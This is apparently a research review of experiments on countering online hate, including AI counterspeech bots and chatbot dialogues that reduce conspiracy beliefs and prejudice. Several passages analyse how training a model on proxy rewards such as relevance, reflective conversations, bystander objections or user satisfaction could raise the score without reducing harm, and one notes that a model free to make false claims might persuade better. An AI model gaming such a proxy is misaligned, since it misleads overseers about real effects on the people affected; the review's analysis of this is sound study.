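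A single reply may be too little to change anyone, and Bär and colleagues suggest trying repeated replies. But this can't explain why their results differ from those of earlier trials, which also sent single replies. Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested a longer exchange in *Taming toxic talk* and still found no effect. Between August 2023 and April 2024, they invited people to talk privately with a chatbot after moderators had removed their toxic comments from seven Reddit communities. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5 and later GPT-4. About 12 percent agreed, and the team randomly assigned these 893 volunteers to a chatbot or to a control group that had no conversation.

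Many of the conversations went well. One person who had insulted somebody told the bot, "I understand and agree," and admitted saying something they shouldn't have. But over four weeks the chatbots made no significant difference to how toxic people's comments were, how much they posted or how many of their comments moderators removed, even when all the chatbot groups were combined. Half the conversations had three or fewer messages from each side, and 893 people spread over seven groups are too few to rule out a small effect. People who had posted more abuse beforehand also had more hostile conversations, so the bot may have persuaded mainly people who were rarely abusive anyway.

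The models were also much weaker than those available in late 2026. Bär and colleagues tried GPT-4 and noticed no difference in quality from Llama 3, but both models are now old. A current model might write less formulaic replies, but it is unknown whether that would change behaviour, because no one appears to have published a completed field trial of public counterspeech by a current model.

### Implications for a model trained on a reward

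Neither Twitter team trained its model on a reward for counterspeech. Both used prompts to direct a general chat model, so their trials didn't test whether such training would help. The tailored replies in the 2024 trial already had much of what a typical reward measures. They were courteous, on topic and opposed to the hateful post, and the researchers had checked them, but they did no better than ten stock messages. Training the model to be still more courteous and relevant would strengthen qualities that had brought no measurable benefit.

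A reward for relevance, measured by how closely a reply addresses the post, would rank almost every tailored warning above every generic one, because the generic warnings don't mention anything the author wrote. But people who received generic warnings wrote fewer hateful posts than those who received tailored ones, though the difference was not reliable enough to conclude that relevance does harm. In *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, crowd workers favoured some tailored replies, but such ratings are no more reliable than relevance for predicting which replies reduce hateful posts.

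The Reddit conversations are a clearer example of a proxy improving without the outcome improving. Partway through, Foote and colleagues noticed that people found the bots condescending, so they rewrote the prompts to be more casual and to ask about online behaviour in general instead of the removed comment. The share of conversations in which people reflected on their behaviour rose from 12 to 34 percent, and the share with hostility fell from 29 to 11 percent. A reward for reflective conversations would have increased substantially, but toxicity didn't fall significantly relative to the control group either before or after the change. Only 9 percent of people accepted the new invitation, compared with 20 percent before, so part of the improvement in the conversations may come from who accepted.

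A trained model could still succeed, because an average effect near zero could include some replies that help and others that do harm. A reward based on measured outcomes might teach a model to write more of the helpful ones. The 2024 trial is too small to identify them, since each tailored reply went to only one person.

*Suppressing the Spread of Pro-Russian Narratives on the War in Ukraine*, by Kobayashi, Ben Gal and colleagues, describes a field trial of a system in which several AI agents repeatedly revise the prompts to make replies more persuasive, emotionally engaging and shareable. The system optimises prompts rather than training a model on a reward, but both methods aim to maximise the same kind of proxy score. A companion paper, *A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement* (2026), reports that the refined replies consistently beat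 a plain language model's replies in a simulated experiment. For the field trial, the team randomly assigned English-language posts on Twitter to receive a reply or none, and tracked likes, reposts and views. The trial's results do not seem to have been published yet.

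## Experiments on bystanders and targets

Most of the field trials measured a reply's effect by what the person who wrote the hateful post did next. But 300 people, including the nurse, read the comment about migrants and flats, and the woman's reply could have a good effect on them even if the man ignored it.

Readers use a comment section to judge what people there find acceptable. If nobody answers a hateful comment, it can look like everyone agrees with it. A reply shows that at least one person rejects it, and may make it easier for others to object. Obermaier and colleagues cite a study in which only 25 percent of Germans who saw hate speech online intervened, so there are many silent readers to encourage. In a bibliography, the Dangerous Speech Project (2021) describes an organised group of counterspeakers whose members said the group emboldened them to reply more often.

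A reply can also do harm. Cypris (2024) points out in a doctoral dissertation, *The Effectiveness of Counterspeech in Mitigating Online Hate*, that platforms promote posts that attract engagement, so a reply may show a hateful comment to people who would otherwise not have seen it. Replying can also draw abuse onto the counterspeaker, and Obermaier and colleagues warn that people could use AI to mass-produce hate aimed at counterspeakers.

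### Answering hateful comments or removing them

Álvarez-Benjumea and Winter (2018), in *Normative change and culture of hate*, compared replying to hateful comments with deleting them. They paid 180 people in Germany to comment on nine pictures in an online forum. The pictures concerned feminism, LGBT rights, refugees and poverty, and each had earlier comments below it. They randomly assigned each person to see one of four versions of these comments.

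Three raters, who did not know which version a person had seen, scored each new comment from 1 (very friendly) to 9 (very hostile). They also marked comments that contained a recognised sign of hate speech, such as a slur or a negative stereotype. The last column counts comments that at least two raters marked.

| Earlier comments in the thread | New comments | Change in average hostility | Scored 7 or more | Marked as hate speech |
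|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly, neutral and hostile | 375 | (comparison group) | 24 | 48 |
| Friendly, neutral and hostile, with replies to the hostile ones | 373 | −0.14 | 18 | 51 |
| Friendly and neutral | 377 | −0.39 | 4 | 20 |
| Friendly only | 344 | −0.40 | 15 | 28 |

Removing the hostile comments made new comments less hostile, but replying to them had no statistically significant effect. Álvarez-Benjumea and Winter explain this by distinguishing descriptive social norms (what people usually do) from injunctive ones (what people think one ought to do). A reply such as "this is a prejudiced judgment" makes the injunctive norm clear, but the hostile comment remains as evidence that people do say such things.

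The experiment is too small to show that replies don't work. The 95 percent interval for their effect runs from about 0.45 points less hostile to 0.17 points more, so replies could have helped as much as deletion did. Replies also weren't the only difference between the threads. The comparison threads had two friendly and two neutral comments alongside the two hostile ones, while the threads with replies had only one of each, which may have made the forum look more hostile. Participants also had no reason to fear a rebuke, because nobody could answer them.

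### Whether bystanders join in

Cypris tested whether seeing counterspeech leads people to write it. In one experiment, Cypris invited 856 people in Germany to visit a mock social media forum five times over two weeks. At each visit they saw 16 news headlines, four of which had hateful comments underneath. During the first three visits, one group saw counterspeech under three of the four hateful comments, and the other saw neutral replies or none. Cypris left the fourth comment unanswered for everyone and recorded who objected to it. At the last two visits, neither group saw any counterspeech.

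| Visit | Objected, no counterspeech shown | Objected, counterspeech shown at visits 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.6% | 17.1% |
| 2 | 13.7% | 14.6% |
| 3 | 16.3% | 18.1% |
| 4 | 20.6% | 26.5% |
| 5 | 17.5% | 25.3% |

Over all five visits, people in the counterspeech group objected 20.2 percent of the time and the others 15.5 percent (p = 0.014). These figures count comments that people wrote. The gap almost closed at the second visit and widened again later, so the results don't show an effect that builds steadily with exposure, but they suggest that the effect can last several days after the last example.

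Stated intentions showed no such effect. Cypris also asked participants how likely they would be to criticise a hateful comment in an imagined thread, and at the first visit the two groups averaged 3.53 and 3.52 out of 7. People often misjudge what they would do, and participants may also have learned only what was normal in this forum. At the first visit, those who had seen counterspeech agreed more strongly that the forum's users spoke out against hate (4.37 out of 7, against 3.09). That gap shrank to half a point at the fourth visit, when the counterspeech was gone.

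In another experiment that supports the effect on behaviour, Cypris showed 866 students and retirees a hateful comment about Czechs or Faroe Islanders, followed by either an objection or a neutral reply. Those who saw an objection were more likely to object to that comment themselves, and to a second hateful comment that nobody had answered. The regression results imply that about 23 percent objected to the second comment if the first objection came from someone in their own group (a student, for student participants), compared with 14 percent after a neutral reply. If it came from the other group, the figures were 16 and 14 percent, though the study can't establish that the sender's group made a difference. Cypris excluded 269 of the original 1,135 participants because they failed comprehension questions after seeing the replies, which weakens the randomization.

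Jia and Schumann (2025), in *Tackling hate speech online*, showed 250 British adults counterspeech that educated or abused the hate speech's author, called on others to intervene, or changed the subject. Overall, the counterspeech did not affect how participants said they would respond, but experiments that measure only intentions may miss an effect on behaviour. Changing the subject did make participants more inclined to ignore the hate, which is a drawback if the aim is to get bystanders to object.

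Obermaier and Schmid (2026), in *Pay it Forward?*, recorded actual interventions by 970 people in a two-day simulation of a social media platform. When other users behaved supportively, participants saw intervening as more normal and felt more responsible, and those who felt more responsible intervened more. This indirect effect can exist without a rise in the total number of interventions.

### Civilbot

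In Cypris's experiments, the counterspeech seemed to come from other users. *Echoes of Norms* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead studied how bystanders react to a bot, Civilbot, whose replies GPT-5 had written in advance. The 52 participants were aged 18 to 27 and were mostly Chinese undergraduates. They said they opposed hate speech but usually stayed silent about it.

Each participant chose eight questions on an imitation of Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. Under each question they read a hateful answer and then Civilbot's reply. Each reply was a question or a statement, had a friendly or sharp tone, and appealed to reason or emotion. These choices combine into eight strategies, and every participant saw all eight in random order.

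Before and after each reply, participants reported how confident they felt about countering the hate and how willing they were to take part. They could also like Civilbot's reply or write their own comment. They rated the reply only afterwards.

Participants found Civilbot fairly credible (3.33 out of 5) but rated the strength of its reasons lower (2.84). In interviews, many described its arguments as formulaic, shallow or off topic. Their confidence and willingness rose only modestly. Civilbot may not have caused the rise, because the study had no group that went without a reply, and people may answer differently the second time they see a question.

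The random order makes comparisons between strategies more reliable. Participants rated appeals to reason higher than appeals to emotion, particularly when the tone was friendly. But none of the three choices had a statistically significant effect on confidence and willingness combined. Sharp, emotional statements were among the worst rated, yet they did relatively well on willingness to take part. With so few participants, this could be due to chance, but it is another case where ratings of a text may not predict its effect.

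The interviews suggest how a reply could be unpopular and still prompt people to act. Good replies gave some participants ideas for their own. One said that Civilbot's answer to an attack on Koreans had brought to mind examples they could use. Others felt that a good reply had done the job for them, so they just liked it. A bad reply made one participant less confident, because an AI with more knowledge of the subject had done poorly. Another participant wrote a comment because Civilbot had "missed the point" and they couldn't resist correcting it. Rewarding a model for the number of bystanders who object after its reply could therefore favour bad replies that people feel they have to correct over good ones that leave them nothing to add.

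Participants also thought that Civilbot should not reply to every post. Some feared that replying to extreme abuse would lead recommendation algorithms to spread it, and preferred that the platform remove it. Others wanted replies only to hateful posts that were already getting attention. The study did not measure whether replies made posts spread further.

### Knowing that an AI wrote the reply

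Civilbot's name and a platform tag identified it as an official bot, and participants disagreed about whether this helped. One said that "people usually won't argue with a robot" and would mostly accept its judgement. But the label seemed to weaken expressions of solidarity. Another participant said that "I stand with" a group only means something when a person says it. Several objected to a machine attacking a human, although the participants' own comments tended to be harsh.

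These remarks can't show how much the label changed people's reactions, because every reply carried it. To measure that, researchers would have to show people identical replies, randomly labeled as coming from a person or an AI. Wang and colleagues suggest varying the conversational style as well, which would separate dislike of bots from dislike of robotic prose. Comparing existing field trials can't isolate the label's effect. The bot that answered Polish tweets about Ukrainian refugees identified itself as a bot, and Bär and colleagues used accounts that looked human, but the trials also differed in language, targets and outcomes.

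Labeling counterspeech as written by a bot also matters for training. Raters who assume that a person wrote "I stand with the migrants in this town" may give it a high score. The trained model would then write such sentences often, and readers who know that a bot wrote them might find them hollow.

### Members of the group under attack

In *I'll be there for you?*, Obermaier, Schmuck and Saleem (2021) ran an experiment with 328 Muslims in Germany. Participants saw a mock Facebook post about daycare centres that had stopped serving pork. One group saw a neutral comment below it, and the other three saw a comment that called Muslims parasites. Two of those three groups also saw a reply that rejected the comment as wrong and appealed to an open society. In one group the reply came from "Mark", who said he was not a Muslim, and in the other it came from "Malik", who said he was.

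The researchers measured threat by asking how discriminated against, degraded, offended and threatened the comment made people feel, on a scale from 1 to 5. Compared with the neutral comment, the hateful one increased threat by 0.91 points on its own, 1.01 points with Mark's reply and 1.08 points with Malik's. Neither reply measurably reduced threat. Given the uncertainty in these estimates, the replies could have reduced it by at most about 0.3 points, a third of the increase that the hateful comment caused.

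However, the questions were about the hateful comment, which is just as insulting after somebody has answered it. The nurse in the housing exchange might find the man's words as degrading as before and still feel better about the town because a neighbour contradicted him. The researchers did not ask participants whether they felt supported, but recommend that future studies do. They also suggest that a single reply may not be enough.

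The replies did make participants less inclined to answer with insults against non-Muslim Germans, by 0.58 points for Mark's and 0.57 for Malik's on a five-point scale (p = 0.04 for each). These are stated intentions, and the evidence is only moderately strong, but it suggests that a reply might stop an argument from turning into mutual abuse. Measuring only the author's behaviour and the targets' sense of threat would miss this benefit.

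In *‘You Got My Back?’*, Van Houtven, Acquah and Obermaier (2024) ran two similar experiments, one on homophobic hate with 225 members of the targeted minority and one on racist hate with 194. Counterspeech was largely ineffective at reducing the harm to participants' attitudes towards the majority. The exception was in the second experiment, where a reply from a member of the majority reduced the threat people felt from milder hate. *The Role of AI in Counterspeech* cites this work as evidence that counterspeech can reduce negative effects on targets, but only that one result supports the claim.

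### What a reward based on the author would miss

A reward based only on whether the author deletes the post or posts less hate would not measure any of these effects on bystanders and targets. A reply that led many people to abuse the nurse would still earn the full reward if the man then deleted his comment.

Deletion also helps bystanders, because it removes the hateful comment from the thread, as Álvarez-Benjumea and Winter did in their experiment. But it is rare. In the perspective-taking trial by Gennaro and colleagues, it took about 28 replies to produce one extra deletion. Usually the comment stays up with the reply beneath it, and a reward based on the comment's author doesn't measure how the two together affect readers. The same trial hinted that other users liked a hateful tweet less after a reply.

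A small effect on each reader can add up. If 1 percent of the 300 people who read the housing exchange would have objected without the reply, that makes three objections. Raising the odds of objecting by about 38 percent, as in Cypris's forum, would make it about four. One extra objection per reply is nearly 30 times the number of extra deletions per reply in the Twitter trial, although an objection may matter much less than a deletion. The effect may also be smaller on a real platform, where objecting can bring abuse that participants in the mock forum did not face.

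## What conversations with AI change in people's beliefs and prejudices

Field trials of counterspeech mostly found small effects or none. Experiments in which people talked privately with a language model for several minutes found much larger effects, and they are the best evidence that AI text can change minds for the better.

### Conspiracy theories

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) recruited Americans who believed a conspiracy theory, such as one about fraud in the 2020 presidential election. Participants described the theory and their evidence for it in their own words. GPT-4 Turbo summarised the belief in one sentence, and participants rated their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100.

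The researchers then randomly assigned people to talk with the model about their theory or about something unrelated, such as whether cats are better than dogs. For the first group, they gave the model each participant's reasons and told it to argue against the belief. The conversations had three rounds and lasted 8.4 minutes on average. Participants knew they were talking to an AI.

Belief in the theory fell by 16.8 points more among people who discussed it with an AI than in the control group in the first study, and by 12.3 points more in the second. In the first study, 27 percent of those who discussed their theory ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2 percent of the control group. The average belief of those who discussed their theory had not changed significantly 10 days or two months later. Even if the 14 percent who didn't complete the follow-up had all gone back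 to their original belief, the effect would still have been 12.7 points. People who considered the theory extremely important to their worldview moved less, by about 6 points.

A professional fact-checker reviewed 128 claims from a sample of the model's conversations and rated 127 true and one misleading. The model therefore persuaded people without making things up, though Costello and colleagues warn that a model allowed to make false claims might persuade even better. For behaviour, they measured only stated intentions. Participants became more willing to unfollow accounts that promoted the conspiracy theory and to ignore or argue with people who believed it, but their intention to join protests in support of it did not fall significantly.

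In 2026 the journal *Science*, which had published the study, issued an expression of concern. Phelan wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. In September 2026, Costello and colleagues released corrected data, with 2,044 people in the main analyses instead of 2,190. Their corrected summary still gives a reduction of about 20 percent that lasts two months. The more detailed figures above predate the correction and may change slightly. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan said that he and his students had reproduced the main finding in two independent experiments, as reported in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

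Later experiments examined why these conversations reduce belief. *Just the Facts*, which tested eight versions of the conversation on 1,297 people, attributes the effect mainly to relevant counterevidence. Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, ran an experiment with 955 people on whether the messenger matters. Dolan (2025) reports in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* that belief fell whether participants thought they were talking to a machine or a person.

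### Antisemitic beliefs and feelings about Jews

Someone can believe that a secret group faked the moon landing without hating anyone. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues tested the same method on antisemitic beliefs. Their 1,224 American participants each endorsed at least one of six antisemitic theories, such as the claim that powerful Jewish families manipulate world events. One group discussed the belief with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a control group talked to it about working from home. A third group read only a statement that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory, with no counterarguments.

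The debunking conversation lowered belief by 13.1 points relative to the control group and by 9.3 points relative to the bare statement. The statement alone therefore lowered belief by only about 4 points. This comparison also makes it less likely that participants were just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear, since the statement made the researchers' view equally obvious.

Feelings about Jews changed much less than beliefs. Across the whole sample, favourability rose by about 1 point out of 100 relative to the control group, which could easily be chance. Among the 266 people who started below 50, it rose by 7.3 points. Many of the others already rated Jews favourably, so their ratings had less room to rise. But the conversation was somewhat less effective at changing the beliefs of the most conspiratorial and antisemitic participants, who are presumably the most likely to post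 hate.

About five weeks later, Rabb and colleagues surveyed 896 of the participants again. Using each person's immediate change to predict their later change, they estimated that roughly half of the initial change remained, both in beliefs and in favourability among those who had started below 50. A direct comparison of the randomly assigned groups still showed an effect on beliefs, but the effect on favourability was no longer significant. The evidence for a lasting reduction in prejudice is therefore weaker than that estimate suggests.

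### Prejudice and partisan hostility

Other teams have tried to change feelings about a group without starting from a false belief. In *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?* (2026), Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues had GPT-4o argue for transgender rights in terms of each participant's moral values, such as fairness or respect for authority. The control group had no conversation. In *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*, Costello, Pennycook and colleagues had a model exchange stories and views about immigration with participants, while a control group talked with it about smartphones.

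Two studies examined hostility between Democrats and Republicans. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) had people question a chatbot that played a typical supporter of the other party. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) varied the chatbot's party and whether it agreed with the participant on an issue the participant chose. For this second study, the table compares an agreeing chatbot from the other party with an agreeing chatbot from the participant's own party. All points are on 100-point scales.

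| Conversation | People | Effect right afterwards | Effect at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transgender rights | 2,877 | 3.9 points warmer | 1.7 points warmer after a week, not significant |
| Undocumented immigrants | 1,108 | Prejudice 0.12 SD lower | Prejudice 2.6 points lower after five weeks |
| Chatbot playing a Republican | 1,104 Democrats | 9.8 points warmer | 1.0 point warmer after a week, not significant |
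| Agreement from the other party | 1,983 in four groups | Gap in warmth between the parties 5.3 points smaller | No significant effect after a month |

Most of these effects faded quickly, and only the immigration conversation had a clear effect on prejudice weeks later. But an effect can also lose statistical significance because fewer participants return for the follow-up. In the transgender rights trial, more than half of the participants didn't return after a week. The estimated effect on agreement with statements supporting transgender rights stayed at about 0.09 points, but in the smaller sample it was no longer distinguishable from zero. The effect on stated willingness to sign petitions or raise the subject with friends shrank by about four-fifths.

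Another weakness of that trial is that about 12 percent of the people assigned to the conversation dropped out before the first outcome survey, compared with 1.5 percent of the control group. If the dropouts were mostly people who disliked the subject, those who remained would look more tolerant even if the chatbot had changed nobody's views. Crabtree and colleagues adjusted for this in several ways and still found an immediate effect, but these adjustments rely on characteristics the researchers had measured.

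*Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) reports two experiments with chatbots on attitudes to the war in Ukraine and to immigration policy. In the first, a chatbot reduced polarization by 20 percentage points, and the effect persisted for a month. This result concerns agreement on policy, but Kim and colleagues found that feelings towards a party can improve while people's own positions stay the same, so a change in one does not establish a change in the other.

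Only one of these experiments observed a choice with consequences. Lira Luttges and colleagues offered 1,069 people either three minutes of conversation with a real supporter of the other party or three minutes of reflection on their own death, and participants had to do whichever they picked. Of those who had talked with a chatbot that played the other side, 67 percent chose the conversation, compared with 61 percent of those who had debated cats and dogs (p = 0.025). The result is encouraging, but people chose right after the chatbot conversation, and their willingness to talk to an opponent doesn't show that they would treat one better. In *Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?*, Jeboda and Dovidio (2026) measured willingness to act on behalf of Latine immigrants among 658 White Americans after five rounds with GPT-4o. People who saw immigrants less as a separate group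 were more willing to act, but this is only a correlation, and the study measured what people said they would do.

The content that works also seems to depend on the target. Counterevidence reduces belief in conspiracy theories. In the immigration conversations, the strongest predictor of reduced prejudice was a sequence in which the model asked about the participant's own experience of immigration, the participant admitted having none, and the model told a concrete story about an immigrant. Purely informational exchanges did not predict change. The researchers didn't assign people to hear stories or facts, so people already open to change may simply have had conversations that went this way. Lira Luttges and colleagues found that their political chatbots differed from the control chatbots more in information that contradicted stereotypes than in warmth. A reward for evidence and a reward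 for storytelling would train different models, and these studies don't show which would reduce prejudice more.

Asking participants which conversation they enjoyed would not show which one reduced their hostility most. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, the conversations that challenged people's expectations reduced hostility more than the others but left participants less satisfied, so a model trained to maximise satisfaction would have learned to avoid them.

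### Deep canvassing by people

Several of these chatbots imitate deep canvassing, in which a trained person has a long, non-judgmental conversation with a voter, listens to their experiences and shares personal stories. In South Florida, 56 canvassers talked door to door with 501 voters for about ten minutes each, encouraging them to take the perspective of transgender people. Prejudice fell, and Crabtree and colleagues note that the effect lasted at least three months. Both transgender and non-transgender canvassers were effective. According to PoliSciData's *Conversations Alone Can Reduce Prejudice*, three field experiments on attitudes towards transgender people and unauthorized immigrants have since tested the approach on a larger scale, with 230 canvassers speaking to 6,869 voters.

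The AI versions have not matched that record for durability. The longest-lasting effect was still present after five weeks, when the researchers stopped measuring, while the transgender rights chatbot's effect on warmth had mostly disappeared after one week. Chatbots are much cheaper and can talk to the same person again, but none of these trials tested whether repeated conversations build up a lasting effect.

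Like studies of chatbots, other research on prejudice often tests short interventions and rarely measures whether behaviour changes for long. Shortening the interventions further risks weakening their effects. *Antidiscrimination Interventions, Political Ads on Transgender Rights, and Public Opinion* reports mixed results from two experiments that shortened perspective-taking and the recall of one's own experiences of discrimination to brief exercises. Social media replies are shorter than almost all the interventions in this literature.

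### From a private conversation to a public reply

Costello and colleagues suggest that AI accounts could reply to people who share conspiracy theories on social media, to benefit both the posters and onlookers. Their experiment didn't test this. Its participants were paid and had agreed to talk privately with an AI. If a man posts that migrants take all the flats and a woman replies in three sentences, he hasn't agreed to a conversation, nobody pays him to read her reply, and 300 people can see how he responds.

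Private conversations reach only people who agree to have them. Only about 12 percent of the Reddit users whom Foote and colleagues invited to talk with a chatbot accepted. If a conversation lowered a hostile belief by 13 points in those 12 percent and did nothing for the rest, the average drop across everyone invited would be about 1.6 points. A public reply needs no invitation, so it could achieve the same average with a much smaller effect on each person it answers, if that person reads it.

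Length probably matters because it limits how much evidence fits. The debunking model's messages often ran to hundreds of words, whereas the bot that answered Polish tweets about Ukrainian refugees was limited to 200 characters. Rabb and colleagues tested a bare statement, the closest thing in these experiments to a short public rebuke, and it had less than a third of the conversation's effect.

It is less clear whether the back-and-forth itself matters. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that neither interactive messages nor messages tailored to the recipient were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In an earlier version of the polarization study, Walter likewise found that chatbots did about as well as static text. By contrast, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found conversation 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than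 a static message. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* also reports that conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories about the July 2024 attempt on Donald Trump's life, in an experiment whose controls included people who read a fact sheet. Even by Hackenburg and colleagues' estimates, a single message has about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation. A substantial written answer may therefore keep more of that effect in a comment section than a one-line objection would, if people read all of it.

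In a conversation, people can also explain why they believe what they do. Among the participants who discussed the "Great Replacement" theory with Claude, 60 percent of the supporting claims were each made by only one person, so a stock rebuttal would miss many of them. Someone replying to a hateful post usually sees only the post. The woman asks for the missing information with "What have you seen that makes you say this?", but her question helps only if the man answers and she replies again.

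Privacy may make people more willing to listen. In one of the studies by Lira Luttges and colleagues, participants on average considered three minutes of talking with a human from the other party as unpleasant as 9.7 minutes of reflecting on their own death, compared with 5.1 minutes if the partner was an AI. The researchers suspect that a chatbot removes the fear of being judged and the need to save face. A public reply brings both back. None of these experiments randomly varied whether other people were watching, so they don't show how much less willing people are to listen in public. But an audience might also help if embarrassment leads someone to delete their post.

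The debunking conversations worked whether people thought they came from a human or a machine, so the sender's identity may be less of an obstacle, at least for factual arguments. But that finding is about conspiracy beliefs and doesn't cover expressions of solidarity, which some of Civilbot's readers found hollow from a bot, or a rebuke from a member of one's own group.

Finally, the laboratory-style studies measured slider ratings or stated intentions, whereas a counterspeech trial measures what people post. The Reddit trial comes closest to linking the two, because it combined private, voluntary conversations with a measure of later comments. It found no significant effect. Brevity alone probably doesn't explain this, since about half of those conversations had more rounds than the debunking ones. The weaker models may have contributed, and so may the subject, because an insult often contains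 no claim that evidence could refute.

Debunking should transfer best to hateful posts that make a factual claim, such as "Migrants take all the flats", which figures on who rents the flats could show to be false. Even then, the experiment on antisemitic theories suggests that the feelings about migrants of a person who believes the claim would change less than the belief itself.

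## Conversation records and the rewards learned from them

Experiments on replies are slow and usually small, but social networks hold years of records of hateful posts, the replies to them and how other people reacted. Researchers can search these records for what tends to follow counterspeech. They can also train a classifier to predict the reaction to a new reply and use the prediction as a reward. The value of that reward depends on whether the replies in the records caused what followed, even though predicted behaviour seems more closely related to harm than a politeness score does.

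### Organised counterspeech on German Twitter

In April 2018 the German television host Jan Böhmermann encouraged his viewers to join Reconquista Internet, a group that set out to answer online hate with "love and reason". Its opponent was Reconquista Germanica, a far-right group that gave its members daily orders about whom to attack. *Impact and dynamics of hate and counter speech online* (Garland, Young and colleagues, 2020) examined 181,370 Twitter conversations from 2015 to 2018 that began with tweets from 23 German news outlets, journalists and politicians.

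They trained a classifier on about nine million tweets by members of the two groups, so in this study "hate" means speech typical of Reconquista Germanica and "counterspeech" means speech typical of its opponents. The classifier's scores agreed well with the judgments of 28 German-speaking raters.

Before Reconquista Internet formed, about 30 percent of the tweets in these conversations were hate and 13 percent were counterspeech. By the autumn of 2018, hate had fallen to around 25 percent and counterspeech had risen to 21 or 22 percent.

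Part of this fall could have come from counterspeech adding to the total number of tweets. If 100 tweets include 30 hateful ones and 13 of counterspeech, adding about 12 more counterspeech tweets raises counterspeech to 22 percent of the total and lowers hate to 27 percent. About three of the five percentage points could therefore have disappeared without anyone posting less hate. Bystanders may still be better off in a thread with more opposing voices, but that is a different benefit from reducing hate.

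The remaining change has several possible causes, including large anti-immigrant rallies in Chemnitz and a counter-rally in Berlin. Garland and colleagues make no causal claims, because they could not find a comparison group unaffected by these events.

The link between counterspeech and later hate also changed direction over time. In 2015 and 2016, more counterspeech on one day predicted less hate the next. After Reconquista Germanica organised, more counterspeech predicted more hate, and once Reconquista Internet was active, it again predicted less. Forecasters trained on records from 2017 and from late 2018 could therefore learn opposite relationships.

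### Counterspeech among people's contacts

*Racism is a Virus* (He, Ziems and colleagues, 2020), a study later extended to March 2021, used 206 million tweets about COVID-19. It tested whether bystanders, meaning people who had not posted anti-Asian hate, were less likely to start posting it after accounts they were connected to had posted counterspeech.

People tend to connect with people like themselves, so the contacts of counterspeakers may already be tolerant, which would make a simple comparison misleading. The researchers therefore kept the network unchanged and shuffled, 100 times, the order in which people had posted hate or counterspeech. People turned hateful less often in the real sequence than in the shuffled ones, as would be expected if counterspeech deters hate. The difference was small, and the researchers conclude only that counterspeech "might deter" the spread of hate.

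Shuffling can't remove the influence of news that reaches everyone at once. In the week after the Atlanta spa shootings of March 2021, counterspeech rose by about 400 percent and hate by 18 percent. Events like this change the order of posts even if no user influences another. The researchers also knew only that two accounts were connected, not whether one person had read the other's tweets.

### Why polite replies can look more effective than they are

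Confounding occurs when something affects both the reply a post receives and what happens afterwards. A calm thread may attract polite replies but would probably have stayed calm without them. A mild author may also get a gentler reply than a furious one and cause less trouble later.

Suppose 20 percent of calm threads and 60 percent of heated ones turn abusive, no matter how anyone replies. Suppose also that people reply mostly politely in calm threads and mostly rudely in heated ones.

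| Threads | Polite replies | Abuse followed | Rude replies | Abuse followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 calm | 80 | 16 | 20 | 4 |
| 100 heated | 20 | 12 | 80 | 48 |
| All 200 | 100 | 28 | 100 | 52 |

In an invented example where tone has no effect, abuse follows 28 percent of polite replies and 52 percent of rude ones. Comparing calm threads only with other calm threads, and heated threads only with other heated ones, removes the difference.

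Confounding can also make counterspeech look harmful. Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers*, found that hateful comments in Reddit's hate communities were 13.5 times as likely to draw counterspeech as other comments. Comparing everyone who received counterspeech with everyone who didn't would therefore mean comparing mostly hateful people with mostly less hateful ones.

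Researchers usually respond by matching, which means comparing cases that were alike before the reply. Lasser, Herderich and colleagues (2023), in *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions*, applied it to more than a million tweets from the German conversations. They matched replies by the language of the tweet being answered and by traits of the user and the discussion, then examined the next tweet from the person who received the reply.

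Plain opinions without insults, such as "I think that's unfair", led to less hate in the next tweet. "Constructive" comments, which include facts, honest questions and pointing out contradictions, had no reliable effect on hate and were followed by more toxicity. Mentioning a group other than one's own was followed by more hate. The woman who answers the comment about flats gives facts, asks a question and names migrants, so her reply has several features that were followed by more toxicity or hate.

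But Lasser and colleagues found too few appeals to empathy to analyse. Records contain only what people already write, so they may lack effective strategies that few people use.

### Newcomers to hate communities

Hickey and colleagues studied newcomers to 104 Reddit communities devoted to hate. They took people whose first comment in a community was hateful and matched them into 16,513 groups of three. In each group, one person had received counterspeech, one had received some other reply and one had received no reply. They matched people on 13 traits, including the wording of the comment, its votes, how busy the thread was and the person's earlier activity on Reddit.

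The outcome was whether the newcomer later posted in another thread of the same community. Counterspeech was associated with a 2.0 percentage point drop in the likelihood of posting again, and hateful replies with a 3.1 point rise. If these associations are causal, 50 counterspeech replies would lead one additional newcomer to stop posting there. The study can't show whether that person changed their mind or moved to a more welcoming platform.

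Counterspeech in these communities was also often hostile, and on average it was 88 percent more toxic than replies that were neither hateful nor counterspeech. The researchers found no reliable link between its toxicity and whether newcomers stayed, but toxic replies more often drew toxic answers in the same thread.

Matching accounts only for recorded traits. A teenager who visits a hate community to provoke people may attract rebuttals and then leave out of boredom. If his first comment looks like a committed member's, matching will pair him with one, and his departure will count as a success for counterspeech. Few such people would be needed to produce an effect of only two points.

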